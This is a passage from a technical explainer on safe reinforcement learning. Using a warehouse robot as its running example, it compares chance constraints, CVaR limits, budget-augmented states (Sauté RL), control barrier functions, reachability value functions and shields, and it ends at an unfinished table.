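Once the bit f is 1, further violations are not counted, so the best policy ignores safety for the rest of the shift. This hardly matters if the robot has already fallen off the dock. But if U is a one-metre strip along the edge, a robot that has strayed onto the strip once is not penalized for being there again that day, whereas the cruder count of unsafe steps would penalize every step there. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* warns of a related problem, that when every safe action scores poorly on the objective, the optimal policy may choose actions that are likely to violate safety. It calls such policies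 "controversial" for many applications.

The length of the period matters too. A robot that falls with probability 0.001 in each shift, independently, has a 63% chance of at least one fall in 1,000 shifts, and if it works forever it will almost surely fall. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) studies the harder requirement that the probability of leaving the safe set at any point in an endless trajectory stay below a limit. The robot could meet this requirement only if its risk per shift shrank towards zero. According to the paper, the best policy may need both randomness and memory of the past.

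### Learning under a chance constraint

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate the chance of failure from trajectories. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does this in two stages. The algorithm first records which trajectories violate the constraint and uses this to estimate gradients for improving the policy. Then it runs the candidate policy on fresh trajectories and computes an upper confidence bound on the violation probability. It accepts the policy if the bound is within the limit and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED". That result may mean only that there were too few trajectories, which can easily happen with a limit as small as 0.001.

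Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also want the limit to hold during training. They write the constraint as E[g] ≤ 0, where g assigns one number to a whole trajectory rather than to each step. For a chance constraint, g is −δ if the trajectory stays safe throughout and 1 − δ if it doesn't, so E[g] is the failure probability minus δ. To estimate how E[g] changes with the policy's parameters θ, they multiply each trajectory's g by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken, and average over trajectories. Using this estimate to lower E[g] makes actions from failed trajectories less likely and requires no model of the environment.

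Each update starts from the direction that would most improve the task and moves to the closest direction ξ that satisfies

αV(θ) + ∇V(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

where V(θ) is E[g] under the current policy, and α and β are positive constants. Well inside the limit, V is clearly negative and the inequality leaves plenty of room. At the limit V is 0, so the update cannot go in a direction that increases V. If V and its gradient are known exactly and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts safe stays safe after every update.

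In practice a learner has only estimates, and Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker result for them. They assume that the gradient of V changes at a bounded rate, that the steps are small enough, that the inequality above has a solution at every update, and that the estimates are bounded and have limited bias. They also require a minimum number of independent trajectories per update. Then, with high probability, a policy that starts within the limit exceeds it during training by at most a margin c̄. Part of this margin is due to bias and part to sampling error, and only the sampling part shrinks with more trajectories. If training starts from an unsafe policy, the violation decays towards the same margin. To satisfy the original limit, an engineer can tighten it by c̄ before training.

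A second result, on the quality of the policy, assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded region where the inequality can always be satisfied with some margin. Training then repeatedly comes close to a point that approximately satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Such a point may not be the best safe policy.

The warehouse robot would need about 12 million trajectories, each one shift long, to reduce the sampling error in V to 0.001 at 99% confidence for a single update. Even that error is as large as the whole limit. Estimating the gradient takes more trajectories, in proportion to the number of policy parameters. The paper acknowledges that its own experiments do not use the required number of trajectories and that its safety guarantees are loose compared with the safety achieved in practice.

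The experiments also train on a discounted version of the union bound instead of the chance constraint itself, because learning tended to stall when the signal showed only whether an episode was safe. Each unsafe step has a cost close to 1, and each safe step has a tiny negative cost. Mestres and colleagues prove that this limit keeps the failure probability below δκ, where κ is 1 without discounting and otherwise grows with episode length. In the humanoid tests, episodes last 500 steps, γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.1, so κ is about 30 and the bound is about 3. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing at these settings. In the drone tests, with 1,000 steps per episode, κ is about 2,300.

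The evidence for the method therefore comes only from its measured results. The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation under limits on its posture. When squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 m above the ground. The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to fly to changing targets while staying 0.1 m away from obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The main safety measure was the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation, over five training runs per method. On all these tasks, the method had fewer violations than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm without safety constraints.

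The squatting test compared more methods. The new method was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO at similar reward. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as the new method when the penalty was weighted correctly, but the correct weight varied greatly between tasks. The trained policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed in its arena. The paper gives no failure rate for the physical robots, so these runs don't show whether the policies fail in fewer than 5% of episodes on hardware.

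### The average over the worst shifts

A chance constraint treats every failure alike. A shift with 6 minutes in the people's aisle and a shift with 400 minutes both simply exceed 5. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) also takes into account how bad the bad shifts are. For a fraction q, it is the average cost over the worst fraction q of shifts. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use a form that is easier to optimise:

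CVaR_q(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/q) E[max(C − ν, 0)] }

where C is the total cost of a shift and ν is a threshold. (They write 1 − α for q.) Raising ν by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second term by the same amount times P(C > ν)/q. The two effects balance when a fraction q of shifts costs more than ν. At that point, the formula adds the threshold to the average excess over it among the worst shifts, which is the average cost of those shifts.

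The robot that spends 20 minutes in the aisle in one shift out of ten and none in the others averages 2 minutes per shift. For q = 0.1 and any ν between 0 and 20, the formula gives ν + 10 × 0.1 × (20 − ν) = 20, so the average over the worst tenth of shifts is 20 minutes. For q = 0.2, the robot spends 20 minutes in the aisle in half of the worst fifth of shifts and none in the other half, so the CVaR is 10 minutes.

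| Aisle time | Average | Average over worst tenth | Chance of more than 5 minutes | Longest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes in every shift | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 minutes in every shift | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 minutes in 1 shift out of 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 400 minutes in 1 shift out of 1,000 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.001 | 400 |

A limit of 5 minutes on the average over the worst tenth of shifts rejects only the robot with the 20-minute shifts. The last robot passes because its one terrible shift is averaged with 99 harmless ones. A smaller q rejects it. If the worst 0.1% of shifts may average at most 5 minutes, then at most one shift in 1,000 can exceed 5 minutes. If more did, every shift in the worst 0.1% would exceed 5 minutes, and so would their average. So a CVaR limit is another conservative way to enforce a limit on probability.

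Solving a CVaR-constrained problem again takes memory. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy generally depends on the history, but that for a fixed threshold ν the quantity to optimise is an ordinary expectation. The problem for a fixed ν is therefore a CMDP in which the robot observes how many minutes it has used, is charged at the end of the shift for every minute above ν, and must keep the expected charge within a limit. For q = 0.1, a CVaR limit of 5 and ν = 3, the expected charge may be at most 0.1 × (5 − 3) = 0.2 minutes. The CVaR limit holds if the policy meets the corresponding limit for at least one ν, so the learner has to search for a suitable threshold as well as a policy.

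CVaR methods differ mainly in how they estimate the tail, according to *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026). Trust Region CVaR uses a differentiable upper bound, while CVaR-CPO trains a network to predict the quantiles of the whole cost distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also learns a distribution of costs, but it raises its Lagrange multiplier when the CVaR of recent episodes' costs is above the limit and lowers it when the CVaR is below. Errors in the learned distribution therefore don't affect the multiplier directly.

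When q is small, there is very little data, since the worst 0.1% of 1,000 shifts is a single shift. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that CVaR estimates and direct counts of violations both become unreliable when violations are rare. It instead uses Cantelli's inequality, under which the chance that C exceeds its mean by k or more is at most σ²/(σ² + k²), where σ² is the variance of C. Every shift helps to estimate the mean and variance, so the estimate is more stable. But the bound has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance, which makes it very cautious. If the robot averages 2 minutes in the aisle, Cantelli's inequality guarantees at most a 0.001 chance of reaching 5 minutes only if the standard deviation is below about 6 seconds.

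### A budget for every shift

The shift budget tolerates no exceptions, so even the robot with one bad shift in 1,000 fails it. As a formula, the requirement is an almost-sure constraint,

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᵀc_T ≤ b) = 1

where c_h is the cost at step h and b is the budget. For the robot, b is 5 minutes and γ is 1.

If costs are never negative, the total can only grow, so it stays within b at the end of the shift exactly when it has stayed within b at every step. The limit on the total therefore becomes a check at each step. At step h, the total is within budget if

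c₀ + γc₁ + … + γʰc_h ≤ b.

Move all the costs before step h to the right-hand side and divide by γʰ. The condition becomes c_h ≤ z_h, where

z_h = (b − c₀ − γc₁ − … − γʰ⁻¹c_{h−1}) / γʰ

is the remaining budget, adjusted for the discount. (The lemma in the survey by Wachi and colleagues prints the total only up to step h − 1, which must be a slip, since the current cost belongs in it.) To keep track of the remainder, the robot doesn't need to store its past costs. It starts with z₀ = b and applies

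z_{h+1} = (z_h − c_h) / γ.

Without discounting, the remaining budget is the original budget minus the cost so far. A robot that has used 290 of its 300 seconds has 10 left. With discounting, the remaining budget grows with each step that incurs no cost, because later costs count for less. For γ = 0.99, a budget of 5 becomes 13.7 after 100 such steps. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same kind of update to learn safe policies from stored data, without new trials.

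A robot can pass the check at one step even though it is already certain to exceed its budget. For example, if it is in the middle of the aisle with one second of budget left, it cannot get out in time. A good policy has to stop entering the aisle before the remaining budget is too small for a crossing. If people can block the aisle for any length of time, the only policy that meets the shift budget with probability 1 is never to enter.

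### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* turns the almost-sure problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by changing the environment and leaving the learning algorithm as it is. The name is short for "safety augmented". For the warehouse robot, it works as follows:

1. At the start of a shift, set z to the budget and add it to the state that the policy observes.
2. After each step, subtract the cost from z and divide by γ.
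3. As long as z is at least 0, give the normal reward. Once z is negative, replace the reward at every step with a large penalty n.
4. Train any standard algorithm on the modified environment.

Suppose the penalty for exceeding the safety budget is infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the best policy in the modified environment has a finite expected penalty, it exceeds the budget with probability 0 and is also the best policy for the original problem. Computers need a finite penalty, so the paper also proves that, under mild continuity conditions, the optimal values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty n grows.

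For any fixed n, a small enough risk can still be worth taking. Suppose a late crossing delivers 10 extra parcels, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people block the aisle and the robot overspends. If the total penalty for overspending is equivalent to 1,000 parcels, the expected penalty is only 0.1 parcels, so the best policy crosses. The finite version therefore expresses a penalty on overspending. Unlike an ordinary fixed penalty, it applies only after the budget has run out, and the policy can take into account how close that point is.

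In 2022, Sootla and colleagues compared their Sauté method with Lagrangian methods and CPO on small simulated control tasks. They trained five policies per method and evaluated each on 100 trajectories. On the pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions of three standard algorithms stayed within budget on every trajectory, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it on some. For each method, 500 clean trajectories support only the claim that the five policies' average violation rate is below about 0.6%, which is weaker than the paper's description of its policies as safe with probability 1. In the more complex Safety Gym environments, a few Sauté trajectories exceeded the budget.

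On a double-pendulum task, the method needed both the penalty and the remaining budget in the state. Without the penalty, the policies behaved like unconstrained ones. Without the remaining budget, they became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. This fits the theory, since a policy without that information has to allow for the worst case. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of trajectories over budget, but values of 10,000 and more increased it again. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because normal task costs were between 0 and 1. So one cannot approximate an infinite penalty simply by making n very large.

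A CVaR limit with α = 0.01 was also tested as an approximation to the almost-sure constraint. The paper's formula would make this the average over the worst 99% of episodes, but the limit's stated purpose suggests that the worst 1% was meant. The limit failed on a robot-arm task and came fairly close to Sauté RL in Safety Gym, though a significant number of trajectories could still exceed the budget.

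Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can work for several budgets. Policies trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than policies trained only with a budget of 60. A warehouse could therefore change the allowance from 5 minutes to 3 without retraining. However, the method does not prevent violations during training, when the policy has not yet learned the penalty for exceeding the budget.

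Later work has tried to establish what information a learner needs to guarantee that a constraint holds with probability 1. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that such almost-sure constraints are problematic for dynamic programming and probably for deep reinforcement learning too. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes several follow-ups to Sauté RL, including Simmer, which changes the budget on a schedule during training to make exploration safer. Another line of work learns the smallest budget that any policy can keep, but it assumes a known minimum probability for every possible outcome. Without this assumption, no amount of data can rule out an event rarer than anything the robot has experienced. If the engineer knows that a long blockage, where possible, occurs in at least 1 crossing in 100, 300 crossings without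 one rule it out with 95% confidence.

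## What can barrier functions and reachability analysis enforce?

A robot can be metres from a wall and already be going too fast to stop before hitting it. Similarly, it can be within its aisle budget but too far from the exit to avoid exceeding that budget. Control barrier functions and reachability analysis both look for the states from which the robot can stay safe forever, which are fewer than the states that are safe now. Unlike a limit on expected cost, they need a model of how the robot moves, but they can enforce the collision ban from the first training step.

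### Distance to the wall is not enough

Suppose the robot is d = 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at v = 6 m/s. It can brake at up to a = 2 m/s². If it brakes as hard as it can, it travels v²/(2a) = 9 m in 3 seconds and stops 1 m short of the wall.

At the same speed but only 5 m from the wall, the distance is still positive, yet the robot will hit the wall whatever it does. A rule that checks only the distance would notice the problem too late. A better quantity is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop,

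h = d − v²/(2a).

h is 1 m in the first case and −4 m in the second. For a robot that is standing still or moving away from the wall, h is d. The robot can keep h at or above 0 forever, because it can always brake fully when h reaches 0.

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) uses the same formula to keep a car in its lane. Here, d is how much farther the car may drift sideways, and v is its sideways speed.

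### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) is a continuously differentiable function h of the state that is non-negative exactly on the safe set. In addition, some available action must always satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the set, h is 0 and may not fall any further. Deeper inside it may fall, but only at a limited rate. With the simplest choice, α(h) = h, a system that starts with h = 1 still has at least e⁻ᵗ left after t seconds, so h never reaches 0.

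Let u be the robot's acceleration towards the wall, so that braking is negative. The distance changes at rate −v and the speed at rate u, which gives

dh/dt = −v − vu/a = −6 − 3u.

The condition −6 − 3u ≥ −1 means u ≤ −5/3, so the robot must brake at 1.67 m/s² or more, which is within its limit of 2 m/s². At 15 m from the wall, h would be 6 and the robot would only have to avoid speeding up. At 9 m, h would be 0 and the robot would have to brake fully.

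*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with earlier conditions that effectively required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. Under that rule, a robot driving towards a wall at 6 m/s would have to brake fully even if the wall were a kilometre away.

The choice of α changes how permissive the filter is, but not which states count as safe. With α(h) = 6h, the robot at 10 m could still coast. Coasting until 9 m from the wall and then braking fully is also safe, but no continuous α allows it, because just before the 9 m mark h is almost 0 and coasting still lowers it by 6 m every second. The barrier condition therefore allows only safe policies, but it rejects some that brake late. A steeper α rejects fewer of them but leaves less time to react.

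When Ames and colleagues call the condition necessary and sufficient, they are making a claim about sets. If some controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set with a smooth boundary, a suitable α exists for that set. This can fail for unbounded sets, and the 2016 paper gives an example of a set that the system never leaves even though no α works.

### Replacing an unsafe action

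A barrier becomes a safety filter when a small optimisation problem runs between the policy and the motors. At each moment the filter solves

minimise ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

If the proposed action satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition. When the robot is at 10 m, the filter replaces a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² with braking at 5/3 m/s², but leaves proposed braking at 1.9 m/s² unchanged.

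In many robot models, the state's rate of change depends linearly on the action u. The constraint is then linear in u, and the problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. The 2016 paper mentions related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

The filter's speed matters because the guarantee assumes the filter corrects the action continuously. If the robot holds 5/3 m/s² for one second, h drops from 1 m to 0.14 m, well below the guaranteed minimum of e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 m. If it holds that action for 1.5 seconds, h falls to about −0.19 m and the robot can no longer stop in time. A slow filter therefore needs an extra margin.

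The nearest safe action may also be useless for the task. If a pillar stands directly between the robot and its destination, the nearest safe action to "drive straight ahead" is to slow down, and the robot can get stuck in front of the pillar forever. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) lists such deadlocks among the open problems of barrier filters.

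### Where a barrier comes from

The formula for the wall came from imagining an emergency stop, and Ames and colleagues describe a general version. The engineer chooses a measure of present safety, such as distance, and an evading manoeuvre, such as full braking. h(x) is the smallest distance reached if the robot starts the manoeuvre in state x, which is again 1 m for the robot at 10 m. Under mild conditions, h is a valid barrier that respects the actuator limits.

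Such a barrier rejects any state that its chosen manoeuvre cannot keep safe, even if another manoeuvre could. Suppose the robot is driving at 6 m/s towards a narrow pillar 5 m away. It cannot stop in time, so a barrier based on braking rejects this state. But if the robot can accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it moves 0.69 m to the side before it reaches the pillar, which may be enough to pass it.

A different approach starts from the plain distance d. The barrier condition cannot restrict the action directly, because the rate of change of d is −v whatever the motors do. The action only appears in the second derivative. Exponential barrier functions therefore limit the second derivative as well, for instance by requiring

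d″ ≥ −d − 2d′.

For the robot at 10 m, this requires braking at 2 m/s², its maximum. But if the robot follows the rule as closely as it can, the required braking rises to 2.43 m/s² half a second later, which is more than it can deliver. The rule does not account for the actuator limit. How to build such barriers for limited actuators was still an open question in 2016. The same paper's first design for cruise control kept a safe following distance in simulation but braked harder than its comfort limits allowed, so the paper derived new barriers from the limited braking force.

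### Computing the viability kernel

Reachability analysis does not rely on a chosen manoeuvre. It computes how well the best possible policy could do from each state. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, here the distance to the wall. The safety value function is

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest ℓ(s_t) over all t ≥ 0.

If V(s) is at least 0, some policy can avoid failure forever from state s. All such states form the viability kernel, the largest set in which the robot can remain safe.

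For an environment without randomness, V satisfies the equation in *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for different robot bodies:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(s′) }

where s′ is the state after action a. The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one later. To solve the equation, start with V = ℓ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. With one-second steps, a robot at 6 m/s gets these values:

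| Updates | Value at 10 m from the wall | Value at 8 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 1 | −1 |

Each update extends the lookahead by one second. The state at 8 m appears safe until the third update, which reveals the collision. In this example, V equals the barrier h because full braking is the best manoeuvre available. In the pillar example, V would also account for swerving.

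In continuous time, the same reasoning leads to a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, and the method is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. The classical solution stores V on a grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, a two-dimensional state needs 10,000 points and a six-dimensional state needs a trillion. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) report in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that practical uses of the grid method have had at most six dimensions.

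People make the calculation harder because the robot does not control them. The usual approach is to treat the problem as a game in which the disturbance, here a person, makes the worst possible moves within known bounds. If the person may keep walking forever, a robot with its back to a wall cannot avoid contact even by standing still. The engineer might therefore narrow the requirement to "never touch a person while moving". A robot travelling at 6 m/s needs 9 m to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 4.5 m in that time, so 6 m/s is too fast when they are 10 m apart. The highest safe speed at that distance is 5 m/s, compared with 6.3 m/s for a wall. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can make a system far too cautious.

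### Learning the safety value

A learner can estimate V from experience without a grid, but the equation above is awkward to learn from. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on updates that are contractions, which bring any two estimates closer together and so lead to a single solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the undiscounted safety update is not a contraction. The equation can also have wrong solutions. For example, if no margin is ever below −100, setting V = −100 in every state satisfies the equation but labels every state unsafe.

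The usual remedy, from work by Fisac and colleagues in 2019, adds a discount factor γ below 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the method to humanoid robots, writes it in terms of cost. In terms of the safety margin it is

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) }.

This update is a contraction with exactly one solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1. But for any fixed γ, the solution gives weight to the present margin even when a collision is certain. For example, a robot moving at 6 m/s that needs 9 m to stop can't avoid a collision at 8.5 m. With γ = 0.9 and one-second steps, the value of this state is +0.84, so the learner classifies it as safe. With γ = 0.99 the value is −0.36, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. But at 8.9 m, where a collision is still certain, even γ = 0.99 gives +0.04.

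El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, building on an earlier value function that multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that shrinks with time. A positive factor cannot change a margin's sign, so the value is negative only if the robot cannot avoid a negative margin. They derive an update for this function, prove that it is a contraction, and find close agreement with grid solutions in numerical experiments. However, if margins are bounded and the horizon is infinite, every safe state gets a value of 0, because the discounted margins shrink toward 0. The value's sign still shows whether a state is safe, but its size no longer shows how large the safety margin is.

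### Sets, combinations and goals

A barrier or a safety value can directly express "stay in this set", provided that the system is able to stay in it. This covers the collision ban and limits on speed, tilt or temperature. Conditions can also be combined logically. If h₁ and h₂ describe two sets, their minimum is non-negative exactly when both conditions hold, and their maximum is non-negative exactly when at least one does. For example, "stay clear of a rectangular shelf" means being to its left, to its right, in front of it or behind it, so it can be expressed as the maximum of four simple functions.

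The minimum and maximum have kinks where one function overtakes another, and a barrier must be differentiable. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, replace the maximum by

h = (1/κ) ln(e^{κh₁} + … + e^{κh_N})

which is smooth and exceeds the true maximum by at most (ln N)/κ. With four functions in metres and κ = 2, the error can be as large as 0.69 m, and it is in the dangerous direction. Subtracting the bound removes the danger but also some free space. A larger κ reduces the error, but it brings back the sharp corners and with them sudden jumps in the motor commands.

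"And" is harder than "or" for another reason. If the robot can stay forever in either of two sets, it can stay in their union by remaining in one of them, but it may not be able to stay in both at once. Suppose avoiding the wall requires braking at 1.67 m/s² or more, while avoiding a forklift close behind requires braking at no more than 1 m/s². The robot can meet either condition but not both, so the quadratic program has no solution. Molnar and Ames's single function is therefore only a candidate that the engineer still has to check. Their definition also assumes unlimited actuators.

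A requirement can also be to reach a goal safely. In a simulation by Molnar and Ames, an ordinary controller moves the agent to a target, and the barrier function only keeps it from hitting an obstacle. Reachability analysis can include the goal in the requirement, so that a trajectory succeeds if it reaches the goal at some time and is safe at every step until then.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for this purpose. A trajectory's value is βᵏ if it first arrives safely after k steps and 0 if it never does, where β is slightly below 1. Unlike the discount in the wall example, this one does not change which states count as successful under a given policy, because every safe arrival has a positive value. With β = 0.99, for example, the value of an arrival after 100 steps is still 0.37. In a random environment, however, a positive value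 means only that success is possible.

Some deadlines also fit, if the safe set shrinks over time. To bring the robot within 2 m of its charger after 60 seconds, an engineer can use

h(r, t) = 2 + 0.5 (60 − t) − r

where r is the distance to the charger in metres. At the start, the robot may be up to 32 m away. The permitted distance then shrinks by half a metre per second, so a robot at the edge has to approach at least that fast. Ames and colleagues use a related trick for a walking robot that has to land its foot on a stepping stone. The requirement concerns only the end of the step, so they replace it with limits on the foot's path that hold throughout the step and lead to the stone. Other researchers have built barriers from signal temporal logic, a language for timed rules.

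A barrier cannot express the recurring duty to get to the charger without a deadline, because the engineer has no schedule for shrinking the set. With a four-hour deadline, the engineer can define the barrier as the time left until the deadline minus the time needed to get to the charger.

### Tolerances, budgets and the order rule

The standard barrier condition cannot express the average limit, because it applies at every moment and a short stay in one shift cannot make up for a long stay in another. An engineer could enforce a budget of 2 minutes in every shift, which would guarantee the average limit but reject many policies that meet it. The standard condition also cannot express the probability limit. If wheel slip has no upper bound, there may be no completely safe action near the dock, and the condition does not allow even a 1 in 1,000 chance of violation. Stochastic versions of barriers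 exist for such cases.

The shift budget does fit once the state includes the remaining budget z. Suppose the robot in the aisle can drive at up to 2 m/s and is x metres from the exit. Then

h = z − x/2

is the number of seconds to spare. With 10 seconds left and 12 m to go, h is 4. When the robot drives to the exit at full speed, both terms fall by 1 per second, so it can always keep h from falling. The budget works like the distance in the braking example, as a quantity that the robot uses up and must stop using in time. One difficulty is that the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the aisle. The engineer can smooth this out by starting to charge slightly before the edge. The barrier also assumes that nobody blocks the exit.

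The order rule is harder to enforce because its memory switches from clean to contaminated in an instant. Suppose the robot picks up chemicals while driving towards the food area at 6 m/s, 2 m from the entrance. It needs 9 m to stop, so h jumps from a positive value to −7 m at the moment of contact. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall, but a jump has no rate of change, so the condition doesn't prevent it.

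The engineer needs a separate barrier for each memory value and a condition for every switch between values. In this example, the robot may handle chemicals only if the barrier for "contaminated" is already non-negative. A continuous memory that varies between 0 and 1 wouldn't work, because the requirement has no "half contaminated" state. Barriers exist for systems with such jumps, but the automaton, which shields use directly, then expresses most of the requirement.

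### What the engineer has to supply

A barrier filter needs the robot's dynamics, its actuator limits and a valid barrier. An error in any of these can invalidate the guarantee. For example, if a wet floor limits the robot's braking to 1.5 m/s², it needs 12 m to stop from 6 m/s. The filter still computes h = 1 m, but the true value is −2 m. According to *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024), barriers are also hard to design, and engineers usually don't know in advance how large the safe set could be.

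Some methods use the barrier only in the reward, without a filter. They subtract a penalty whenever dh/dt falls below −h. This needs no optimisation while the robot is running, but the barrier no longer restricts the robot's actions. As with a fixed penalty on aisle time, a learner may violate the condition when the extra reward outweighs the penalty, and it has to violate the condition during training to learn the penalty's size. Guerrier and colleagues therefore class reward changes as soft constraints and filters as hard ones.

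Adding a filter only after training causes a different problem. The policy was trained without having its actions replaced, so it may end up in situations it has not learned to handle. If the filter is active during training, the policy can adapt to it.

### What learned barriers guarantee

Many recent methods train a neural network to act as the barrier function. The formal guarantee then holds only if the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere, including in states not in the training data.

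An ordinary barrier function needs a model of the dynamics at run time to predict how each candidate action changes h. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that instead learns a function of both the state and the action. The filter can use this function to check whether, for example, braking at 1.7 m/s² in the current state is safe. The method needs records of what happened after past actions, but no equations of motion.

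The guarantee depends on how He and colleagues train the function. In one version, the learner starts from an expert controller known to be safe. For deterministic systems, they prove that the filter always finds an action and that the system satisfies its original constraints, provided the learning error stays below a known bound and the constraints are tightened to allow for it. In another version, reinforcement learning replaces the expert. The error can then in principle be unbounded, and they state that this version offers no formal guarantee. Their tests used simulated vehicles.

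In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will avoid failure over a fixed number of future steps. A filter then makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the predicted safety from falling too fast. In simulations with noisy actions, pushes and uneven ground, the robot failed less often than with PPO alone or with another learned barrier, and it earned similar rewards. These tests are evidence that the method makes the robot safer, but they don't prove that it will avoid failure.

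Standard barrier conditions check only one step ahead, which Ju and colleagues criticise as short-sighted. The criticism applies to barriers that are poorly chosen or poorly learned. The function d − v²/(2a) accounts for the whole emergency stop, so checking its current rate of change is enough. Predicting over a fixed horizon has a similar weakness. The robot at 8.9 m and 6 m/s takes more than two seconds to hit the wall, so a two-second prediction would miss the collision. Longer horizons catch more such cases, but Ju and colleagues found them harder to train and sometimes too cautious.

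A network can also be checked after training. Testing sample states can find errors but cannot rule them out, so verification methods compute bounds on the network's output over whole regions of states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) aims to make this practical for larger networks, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) combines verification with a search for counterexamples. A successful check proves that the barrier is valid, but only for the model used in the check. For example, a proof that assumes a dry floor does not cover a wet one.

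## What can a shield enforce when no violation is allowed?

Barrier functions were hard to apply to the order rule because the robot's memory switches instantly from clean to contaminated. A shield tracks that memory directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this kind of filter to reinforcement learning. The engineer supplies a formal rule and a finite model of the environment, and a program works out in advance which actions could lead to a violation. While the robot runs, the shield blocks those actions and allows all others.

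### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

The construction has five steps:

1. Turn the rule into an automaton with a violated state, such as the three-state automaton for the order rule.
2. Describe the environment by another automaton, which lists what may happen after each action. This model, called an abstraction, contains no probabilities and can omit details that don't affect the rule, but it must include everything that can really happen.
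3. Combine the two automata. Each combined state records both the state of the environment and what the rule's automaton remembers.
4. Remove all combined states in which the robot has broken the rule. Then remove every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome among the states already removed. Repeat this until a round removes nothing.
5. While the robot runs, keep track of the combined state, and allow an action only if all its possible outcomes are among the remaining states.

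In symbols, let W₀ be the set of combined states without a violation. Each round then computes

W_{k+1} = { g ∈ W_k : some action has all its possible outcomes in W_k }.

With finitely many states, the rounds must stop at some set W. This set is called the winning region because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. W is the viability kernel of the combined system. Each round extends the lookahead by one step, like an update of the safety value function, but gives a yes or no for each state instead of a distance.

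Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the lookahead with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, the outflow is at most 1 litre per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. The combined model has 602 states. The resulting shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would not immediately break a rule, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres.

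### The order rule on a small grid

Suppose the warehouse has six cells, and the robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell at each step.

```
chemicals — hall — belt 1 — belt 2 — food
             |
            wash
```

The robot handles chemicals whenever it is in the chemicals cell and washes whenever it is in the wash cell. The two belt cells form a conveyor belt that other people switch on and off. The robot can drive on the belt normally when it is off, but when the belt is on, it carries the robot one cell towards the food area, whatever the robot does.

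Six cells and three memory values give 18 combined states. Six of them are violated, and another three, such as being clean in the chemicals cell, cannot occur. The program starts with the other nine.

| Round | What it removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
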